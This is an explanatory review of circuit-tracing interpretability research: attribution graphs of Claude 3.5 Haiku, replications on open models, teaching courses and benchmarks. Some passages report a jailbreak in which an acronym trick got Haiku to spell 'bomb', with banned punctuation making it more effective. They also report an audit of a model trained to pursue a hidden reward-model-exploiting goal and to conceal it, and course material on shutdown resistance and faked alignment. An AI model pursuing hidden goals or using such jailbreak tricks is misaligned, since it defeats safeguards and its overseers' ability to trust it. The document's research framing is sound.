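The method explains a head's score at each position but not the competition between positions, which also determines where the head attends. It labels heads only by their role on one prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what a head does across many texts.

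### Public tools and newer versions

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making these graphs and an interface on the website Neuronpedia. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters and needs only a prompt, whereas earlier tools required a dataset and a measure of success. Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

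Other groups have mostly confirmed that cross-layer transcoders work better than per-layer ones, though Lindsey and colleagues say the difference is not dramatic. They also trained transcoders for GPT-2 to match the model's output more closely. The match improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so a closer match doesn't guarantee a better graph.

Several improvements followed in 2026:

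- Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that replace the attention layers as well as the MLP layers with interpretable parts. The research group OpenMOSS developed the method.
- *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share a budget of active features instead of giving each a fixed number. This raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 on 100 prompts, which still leaves 38% of the influence coming from error terms.
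- *ADAG* (2026) groups features into supernodes and describes them automatically.

*ADAG* uses ordinary MLP neurons as its nodes instead of transcoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with neurons and got similar results. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much harder to interpret than transcoder features, but expected neuron graphs to give useful insights. It is therefore not settled whether researchers need transcoders to trace circuits.

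### Compared with the older cases

| Case | Unit | Scope | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Neuron | Any image | Many independent tests and a hand-built copy |
| Induction heads | Attention head | Any repeated sequence | Weights in small models, behaviour and ablation in larger ones |
| Indirect-object circuit | Attention head at a token position | Sentences from 15 templates | Knocking out the heads outside the circuit |
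| Attribution graph | Group of features at token positions | One prompt | Changing selected groups in the original model |

An attribution graph uses transcoder features, which are finer units than attention heads. Their drawback is that they belong to a second network that researchers trained to imitate the model, not to the model itself.

The narrow scope matters when researchers want a general rule. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2's greater-than task, which others had already explained with the older methods. For a war that began in 1711, the graph contained features that promote later years, some active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that comparing graphs for many starting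 years could give a more general view.

The tests also measure different things. Knocking out everything outside a circuit measures how well the circuit does the task alone. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure this for their simplified diagrams, because these often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that a prompt is about mathematics. Their interventions test whether the parts in a diagram matter, but the diagrams have no equivalent of the indirect-object circuit's 87% faithfulness score.

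## What the attribution graph studies of Claude showed

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose and labelled groups of features before testing them in the original model.

The attribution graph studies give the strength of a change to a feature as a multiple of its normal activation, so −2× sets a feature with a normal activation of 3 to −6.

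### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with 98% probability. It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both an indirect and a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". In the indirect route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the score for "Austin". In the direct route, an edge connects the Dallas features to the features that promote "Austin".

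*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the effects of inhibiting five groups of features in turn, each at −2×. The probability of "Austin" stayed at 91% when the features for the word "state" were inhibited, but fell to 6% or less for each of the other four groups. With the Dallas features inhibited, the model mostly named the capitals of other states (Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%), as we would expect if it still had the instruction to name a capital but had lost the information about which state.

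They then drew graphs for five similar prompts about other places, took the features for each region, and inserted them into the Dallas prompt while inhibiting Texas at −2×:

| Features inserted | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | +2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | +2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | +8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | +8× | Beijing | 66% |
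| Byzantine Empire | +8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps are good evidence that the second step exists and works for whichever region the features represent. They don't show how much of the usual answer comes from this route and how much from the shortcut. Inhibiting Texas at −2× doesn't show this either, because it suppresses "Austin" as well as removing the support for it.

Lindsey and colleagues did not know why regions other than American states needed four times the strength, but suggested that the features for those regions may fit the circuit less naturally. They were also puzzled by features in late layers that activate just before "Austin" but lower its score. They found similar features on other prompts and suspected that these regulate the model's confidence, as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small seems to do. They did not know why such features are so common or why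 they are prominent only in late layers.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to be improvising, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last word to produce "rabbit".

The graph instead led back to the line break before the second line, where features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These later influenced the choice of the final word, and the "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like" earlier in the line. The researchers concluded that the model picks candidate endings in advance and writes towards them, which they call planning.

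They tested it with five interventions at the line break. With the second line held fixed through "starving", the model ended the line with "rabbit" 81% of the time. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at −10× made it end with "habit" 95% of the time. Replacing the rhyming sound with "ee" (the original sound at −10×, "ee" at +10×) made "chimpanzee" the most common ending, at 42%. Steering towards "green" at each token in turn worked only at the line break.

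The results were less tidy when the model wrote the whole second line afresh, 500 times for each intervention:

| Intervention at the line break | Ends in "rabbit" | Ends in "habit" | Ends in "it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 34% | 34% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | 2% | 26% | 44% |

Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated lines ending in that word, but it also made lines ending in "habit" less common. The model therefore doesn't simply switch to its other candidate, as the test with a fixed line might suggest. Injecting "green" while suppressing both candidates had a much clearer effect, with 73% of the new lines ending in "green".

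The study also tested injection on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word ("rabbit" or "green") in 70% of cases. One of the published lines with "rabbit" injected ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features in the other half or the model had not planned.

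### Adding by two routes

Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly using two parallel sets of features. Ameisen and colleagues traced them in the companion paper, and Lindsey and colleagues reproduce the graph. One set is approximate and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other deals only with last digits. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. If "near 92" meant 88 to 97 (a range invented here for illustration), 95 would be the only number that fits both.

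The evidence for what these features respond to is broader than in the other cases because the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in either order, should respond to 200 of these sums, which is easy to check on a plot.

They also found the same feature active in text that contained no explicit sum. One example was an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model changed the year to 1998. This is stronger evidence than another arithmetic prompt would have provided, because the feature had a predictable effect in a context very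 different from the one in which they identified it.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model learns to do arithmetic and to explain it through separate processes. They did not establish how the model recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition, or how it finds the numbers to add.

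### When the model claims to know a name

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him, but when asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". The graph for the Batkin question contains a group of "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that are active in any conversation with the assistant. Unfamiliar names make the "can't answer" features more active. The researchers therefore suspected that declining is the default, and that features for familiar people and known answers switch it off.

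The researchers confirmed part of this by activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and the model then named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

The same circuit may explain how some false answers arise. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known co-author of the study. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline. The model seems to have treated familiarity with the name as a sign that it knew the answer.

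This case is less complete than the other three. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline, and the interventions that did work had to be strong relative to the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues took both results to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and shown that steering them can cause refusals and false answers. Their results give some independent support for the features, but not for the connections between them.

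### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The estimate is informal, and it doesn't follow that the other three-quarters of prompts work in the same way but happened to be harder to trace. The method may succeed more often where the mechanism is simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 37.5% of prompts involve a neat sequence of steps, and that the method succeeds on half of those but on only a tenth of the rest. The overall success rate is then

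$$0.375 \times 0.5 + 0.625 \times 0.1 = 0.25$$

Neat mechanisms would make up three-quarters of the successes, though they account for barely more than a third of the prompts.

Publishing only successes weakens claims about how often a mechanism occurs, but does little harm to claims that it exists. The swap from Texas to California worked, and failures elsewhere don't change that. The paper calls its cases "existence proofs", but it also states that Haiku "routinely" uses several internal reasoning steps, which a selected set of cases can't establish. A list of all the prompts tried, with the reason for each failure, would have helped readers much more than the single figure.

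The work is also slow. The researchers say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, and the tests take more time. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and warns that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools.

### Counting characters on a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same model, shows what analyzing features separately can miss. It investigates how Haiku determines when to start a new line. Many text files break their lines at a fixed width. To continue one correctly, a model has to track how many characters it has written since the last break, although it receives tokens rather than characters.

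Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional space. Families of features divide up this curve, with each feature active over part of it. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which helps the model estimate how far it is from the edge of the line.

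A simplified version with circles shows why twisting is useful. Let the count so far be $i$ and the line width $k$, and represent them as the points $(\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$ and $(\cos \omega k, \sin \omega k)$. If a head rotates one circle by an angle $\omega d$ before comparing them, its attention score is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - d)\big)$$

This is highest when exactly $d$ characters remain. With $d = 5$, the same rotation works at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 75 of an 80-character line. (A circle repeats itself, so a real model would need more dimensions to avoid confusing distant counts.)

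A description of the same comparison in terms of features is much longer. Ten features for the count and ten for the width make 100 pairs, and a researcher who looked at them one by one might never notice that they all follow from one rotation. The features still correctly indicate which part of the range the model is in, but they divide a continuous quantity into pieces, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do with orientation.

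The study also avoids one weakness of the earlier cases by following a quantity over its whole range, which supports a general rule. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) partly reproduces the work on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, though not all of its findings match Anthropic's. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several models and finds that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks. It also finds cases where automatically written descriptions of position features were wrong.

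### Repeating the work on open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the Haiku experiments, so other groups have looked for the same mechanisms in models they can download. In the joint review from August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, also activates Texas features before features that promote "Austin", and that it also has the shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". By then, people had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on the Neuronpedia website.

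Hanna and Mueller used the public tools to study how Llama-3.2 1B processes fragments like "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. They found features that track where clauses end, and changing these features altered how the model continued the sentence.

This is useful confirmation that the method works beyond one company's model, although it is not fully independent. The review's core contributors include Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who led the two original papers. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship built the most widely used library, though EleutherAI and Goodfire each wrote their own version. According to the review, the behaviours found in small models are often less exciting than those in Haiku, and in many cases error nodes block the important paths.

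Planning has attracted the most follow-up work. The organisers of a project funded through Manifund, a site for research grants, objected that Anthropic had provided only one piece of evidence, from one prompt. The objection overlooks the 25 poems with injected words, but it is fair to the detailed account, which traces one couplet. *What's the plan?* (2026) developed its own methods for measuring planning in rhymed poetry and question answering, and reports planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Earlier work had found no evidence of planning in small models. Support from a different method is stronger evidence than another attribution graph would be, because different methods are less likely to share the same errors.

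### Where the graphs can mislead

A transcoder's features can suggest a procedure that the model doesn't use. For example, the joint review reports that when a model has to rhyme with "bent", the graph shows separate features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", alongside one for the rhyme itself. The reviewers could not tell whether the model combines several rough clues or the transcoder split one representation into several.

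The same doubt applies to addition, where the graphs show memorized digit sums instead of the number helix that other researchers found. But Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons instead of transcoder features, also concluded that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics. So transcoders aren't the only reason arithmetic looks piecemeal.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* offers a way to rely less on transcoders. It found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. A mechanism that appears in both neurons and transcoder features is less likely to be an artefact of either.

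Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, which causes a different kind of error. Lindsey and colleagues demonstrated this in their own study. A trick prompt got Haiku to spell out "bomb" from the initials of other words and start to comply, but it refused at the beginning of the next sentence. The graph linked this refusal to features that mark a new sentence. When the researchers set those features to zero and kept attention fixed, the model mostly refused more directly. When they let attention change, it went on complying. The features therefore contributed to the refusal mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph leaves out.

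In the multilingual case, too, the step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing where heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method. Later tools address this gap, and Neuronpedia now has a version of the Dallas graph, made with OpenMOSS's method, that includes nodes for attention. Lindsey and colleagues respond to such problems more broadly by calling their current method a stepping stone. They doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to understand models, and think the tool should be judged by what researchers discover with it.

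### Looking for a hidden goal

Safety audits would test the method hardest. Lindsey and colleagues tried it on a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The model exploited supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its training had included invented documents describing these biases and had penalised it for mentioning the biases.

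The researchers found a feature for these biases that was active on all 100 of their short prompts in conversational format, but on only one of them when that format was removed. They had trained the transcoder without any conversational text, so it did not learn this pattern from examples.

Inhibiting this and related features reduced the behaviours the biases encourage. The probability of the model ending a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself fell from about 48% to 12%. Across 50 samples, the rate at which it urged people to call the emergency services after a question about law schools fell from 42% to 6%. But its habit of recommending chocolate for soup came mostly from other features. The model had been trained on that habit directly, and seemed to have learned it separately from the general goal.

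The researchers already knew the goal they were looking for, so the result doesn't measure how well the method would find an unknown goal. They warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, and that finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. The joint review proposes a better test, a benchmark of models with secret knowledge or goals for researchers to discover.

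### Measured against the older cases

The group that studied curve detectors used several kinds of evidence that could fail independently. In most of the Haiku cases, the graph and the interventions rely on the same transcoder, so an error in its features could affect both. In the strongest cases, the researchers also tested a prediction from the circuit on the model's ordinary behaviour. For example, the graph for the trick prompt suggested that Haiku needed a new sentence to start refusing, so they asked it not to use punctuation, and the trick became somewhat more effective. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in GPT-2 small in a similar way, by writing misleading sentences.

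The studies explain little at the level of weights. The closest attempt concerns refusals. Lindsey and colleagues followed the transcoder's prompt-independent weights from features for particular dangers to a general "harmful request" feature, and from there to features for refusing. They compared this with graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen consistently influential features. This analysis extends somewhat beyond a single prompt, but it uses the transcoder's weights, whereas Elhage and colleagues derived induction from the weights of the model itself.

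The Haiku study also includes few measurements of how much its diagrams leave out. It does include them for a set of translated prompts, such as one asking for the capital of Peru in three languages. The features in those diagrams made up 0.8% to 2.6% of the graph's nodes and carried 10% to 58% of the paths. That is a large share for so few nodes, but at the lower end, 90% of the paths run through features the diagram doesn't show. Wang and colleagues at least set numerical criteria that their circuit could fail.

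The clearest step backwards is in access. Anthropic published interactive versions of the graphs, so anyone can check whether a feature's label fits the texts that activate it, but outsiders can't draw a new graph of Haiku or try a different ablation. Zhang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit's missing errors because they could run GPT-2 small on another 100,000 sentences, and no outsider can do the same for the Texas features in Haiku.

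## What newcomers are taught and tested on now

A beginner can run GPT-2 small in a free online notebook, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Course authors therefore have a practical reason to keep the older examples, and most have kept at least two.

### How the cases entered the courses

Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction-heads paper at Anthropic and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made much of the early teaching material. He recorded *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* and a video walkthrough of the indirect-object paper with three of its authors. In the indirect-object video, he called the circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model", so teachers had few others to choose from.

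Neel Nanda's early guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses the three examples differently. It suggests *Zoom In*, where the curve detectors appear, to readers who don't yet know what the field is. It uses exercises on induction heads to teach the software, and the indirect-object analysis as a template for attacking a new problem. The walkthrough of that analysis with its authors also lists follow-up projects, starting with three-letter acronyms. Another group published a circuit for acronyms in GPT-2 small in 2024, which fits Kuhn's idea of an exemplar as a solved problem that researchers use as a model for solving new ones.

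The template is TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that Nanda wrote for his software library. Before running any experiment, he sets out two ways GPT-2 small might avoid answering "John". An MLP layer could delete the repeated name, or an attention head could be steered away from it. To tell them apart, he measures which components write the answer. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs $o_c$, so the logit difference splits into one term for each component:

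$$\text{logit difference} \approx \frac{1}{s}\sum_c \left(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}\right)\cdot o_c$$

Here $u$ is the direction the model reads as the logit for a name, and $s$ is the factor that rescales the stream. If the largest terms come from heads that attend to "Mary", the second idea is better.

The notebook also teaches students to choose prompts in pairs. The model scores the right name higher than the wrong one by 1.72 when Sid gives Dan an apple, and by 5.28 when Dan gives it to Sid. The model evidently has some bias toward "Sid", or toward the name mentioned second, and averaging the pair cancels this bias and leaves 3.50. The average over only eight prompts in the notebook is 3.55, almost the same as the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on 100,000 sentences.

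Nanda says he will "skimp on rigour" to find suggestive evidence quickly, and admits he is cheating a little because he already knows the answer. Students who start here learn to find circuits long before they learn to test them.

Course pages from David Bau's lab at Northeastern University put more weight on testing. In October 2024, Demidov and Goswami used induction heads to teach QK and OV circuits, composition between heads and in-context learning. A week later, *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024) used the indirect-object circuit to teach faithfulness, completeness and minimality. It gives the formula for each criterion and the circuit's faithfulness score of 87%. It leaves out the result of the greedy search, so a student could miss that this circuit, the best-known example for these criteria, failed the completeness test in that search.

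### What ARENA kept and added

ARENA, an AI safety training programme in London, publishes its exercises for anyone to use. Highlights of an older edition, ARENA 2.0, included locating induction heads in a two-layer model and finding the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Both were still first-week topics when ARENA taught 29 participants in January 2026. That week also covered superposition, sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Participants rated their confidence in identifying circuits at 4.2 out of 10 before the course and 8.7 after it.

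A larger change came weeks later. *New ARENA material* announced eight exercise sets, none of them about the three older cases. One covers attribution graphs, another probes, and a third activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other five form a new chapter on worrying model behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or pretending to share the developers' aims. ARENA first taught the new interpretability material in its May–June 2026 course.

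The new sets did not replace the old ones. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* lists twelve interpretability sets as of August 2026, one of which is still devoted to indirect-object identification. None of the titles mentions curve detectors. Newcomers therefore still seem to read about curve detectors but do exercises on induction heads and indirect-object identification.

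### The indirect-object circuit as an answer key

Researchers who automate the search for circuits need problems with known answers. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, which works backwards through a model's connections, starting from the output. It replaces the activation passing along each connection with one from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. To test the method, Conmy and colleagues treated published circuits, including the one for indirect-object identification, as the right answers. They counted how many of the connections in those circuits ACDC recovered and how many others it kept.

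This answer key contains mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a published circuit has 100 connections, of which 20 are unnecessary (roughly the share that Shi and colleagues found), and that it omits 10 connections the model uses. A perfect method would return 90 connections, 80 from the key and the 10 it omits. It would be marked as missing 20% of the circuit, and 11% of its answer would count as wrong, while a method that reproduced all the human mistakes would get full marks.

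The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) partly avoids this. It deliberately combines tasks that researchers had studied extensively (indirect-object identification and arithmetic) with tasks they had not (two kinds of multiple-choice question). MIB scores a circuit by its faithfulness, so it doesn't need a human list of heads. But another part tests whether methods can locate variables such as the position signal, and that part still relies on a human account of the task. MIB also keeps some test prompts private so that nobody can tune a method to them, but the indirect-object circuit itself has been public since 2022.

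The task remains a default choice in research, and four of the 2026 papers discussed earlier use it.

### Circuits recited from memory

Published answers are a bigger problem when the researcher being tested is a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that receives the components of a known circuit and has to work out what each one does. The agent proposes hypotheses, runs patching and attention experiments, and revises its hypotheses. A second model, GPT-5, then judges which of the published descriptions each explanation matches. The six test circuits included indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small and in a Pythia model.

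The agent did fairly well. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without any experiments or web access, it recited most of it. GPT-5 also recalled parts. Here are both answers beside the published circuit:

| Class | Published heads | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2, 4.11 | 0.1, 0.10 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10, 1.4, 2.2, 3.0 | None |
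| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.8, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.6, 7.9 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | None | 10.7 |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads | None | 10.10 |

In the five classes it covers, Claude places all 16 heads correctly but adds two false entries, 1.4 and a second listing of 2.2. GPT-5 names ten heads and gets seven right. Of the other three, 7.6 is not in the circuit, and 0.1 and 0.10 are duplicate-token heads. GPT-5 also wrongly credits the work to Anthropic and wrongly describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's logit directly. These errors probably had little effect on its judging, because as judge it could choose from the published descriptions.

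Recall doesn't fully explain the agent's performance. Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled copies of themselves. Accuracy barely changed at moderate noise but fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled. A model working purely from memory would not have needed the data. The agent's final account of head 9.9 also reads like a flawed conclusion from experiments, because it describes the head as a specialised detector of human recipients instead of a general name mover that other heads steer.

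A model can also guess the answer, which is a further problem. Claude did not recognise another of the six circuits, the one that tracks which box each object is in, but it still gave a plausible outline of the published mechanism without running anything. The published answers are also not always right. Earlier researchers labelled Pythia head 2.6 a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

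Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swap the QK and OV circuits separately and define the distance between two heads as

$$d(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD measures how far a swap moves the predicted probabilities. A grouping of heads then gets a score between −1 and 1, which is high when heads are closer to their own group than to any other. For the indirect-object circuit, the published classes scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The published classes clearly beat chance, but 0.21 is far from a clean separation.

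### Possible successors

Attribution graphs are the strongest candidates to succeed the older cases in teaching. They let a student trace the answer to a single prompt through features and MLP layers, which the older language-model cases don't teach. Teachers use them widely. In ARENA's exercises, students code a graph themselves, including the pruning, before they use the public library. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, mentions the graphs in its interpretability week, and *AI Interpretability*, a university syllabus, assigns the Haiku study.

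Modular addition teaches what a complete explanation looks like. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It represents each number $a$ by $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$ at a few frequencies $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

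and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit that depends on $\cos w(a+b-c)$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. At any single frequency, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so the model adds several frequencies, each with different near misses. The case also shows a circuit forming gradually before the model suddenly starts getting unseen sums right. ARENA still has a set on it, and Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers similar exercises every month on small models that, for example, count the distinct symbols in a list. But the model was trained to do nothing except add, so its neatness is weak evidence about language models.

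In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make the model itself easier to understand. They trained transformers with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then pruned each model down to the part needed for a simple task. The remaining circuits in these language models were often small enough to follow neuron by neuron, as with the curve detectors. This work shows that interpretability can be a goal of training, but the resulting models are less capable, and the researchers had trouble keeping larger ones interpretable. Lin and colleagues studied these models in their 2026 work on circuit tracing, though no title in ARENA's list mentions them.

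Anthropic's *A Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) takes its central term from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised processes share information by broadcasting it through a common workspace. Looking for such a workspace means studying how a model shares information across tasks, which researchers can't learn from a circuit for one task. MAIA lists the paper as recommended reading alongside work on detecting deception and hidden goals. This is an early sign of interest, and a much weaker one than students already building attribution graphs themselves.

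### What beginners should work on

By September 2025, Nanda regarded both the indirect-object style of circuit analysis and the study of toy models like his own as past fashions. He still thought beginners should learn activation patching and do ARENA's exercises on it. He complained that once researchers had found the components behind a task, they seldom had an obvious next step, because a whole head or layer often has no clear meaning. He now thought a new circuit should reveal something surprising about the model, and that attribution graphs were the better way to look for one. He considered completely reverse engineering a model more or less doomed, because models have a long tail of minor heuristics beneath some understandable structure.

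In December 2025, Google DeepMind turned this into a programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and asked other researchers to join. It recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on a proxy task, a test that stands in for the real problem. It welcomes curiosity-driven work, but with a time limit and a proxy task to check the result. It also advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. Nanda had already told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he was "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

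The evidence for the simpler methods is mixed. In one contest to find a model's hidden goal, teams with interpretability tools came first and third, and a team without access to the model's internals came second. Nanda himself calls the result ambiguous.

Defenders of the older aim have two main replies. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its likely results within ten years. This is a fair warning against demanding quick results from everyone, but Newton and Darwin were far more successful than most people who followed their curiosity.

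*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 reply, objects more specifically to how the pragmatic approach compares methods. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and the approach compares them with less demanding methods that ignore the model's internals. The reply argues that researchers will then continue whatever work wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The description may be invented, and researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced it. The reply concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measured result.

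That choice seems too stark, since a claim to understand something also needs a test it could fail. The indirect-object circuit looked well understood until Zhang and colleagues checked whether it reproduced the model's mistakes. But the objection does identify a gap in the pragmatic advice. A proxy task can show that a method works without showing why, and the reason matters if the method later has to work on a different model.

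The argument matters less in practice for beginners than it might seem, because someone who prefers full reverse engineering would still need the same patching exercises first. Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then a few weeks on projects of one to five days each, before attempting anything original.
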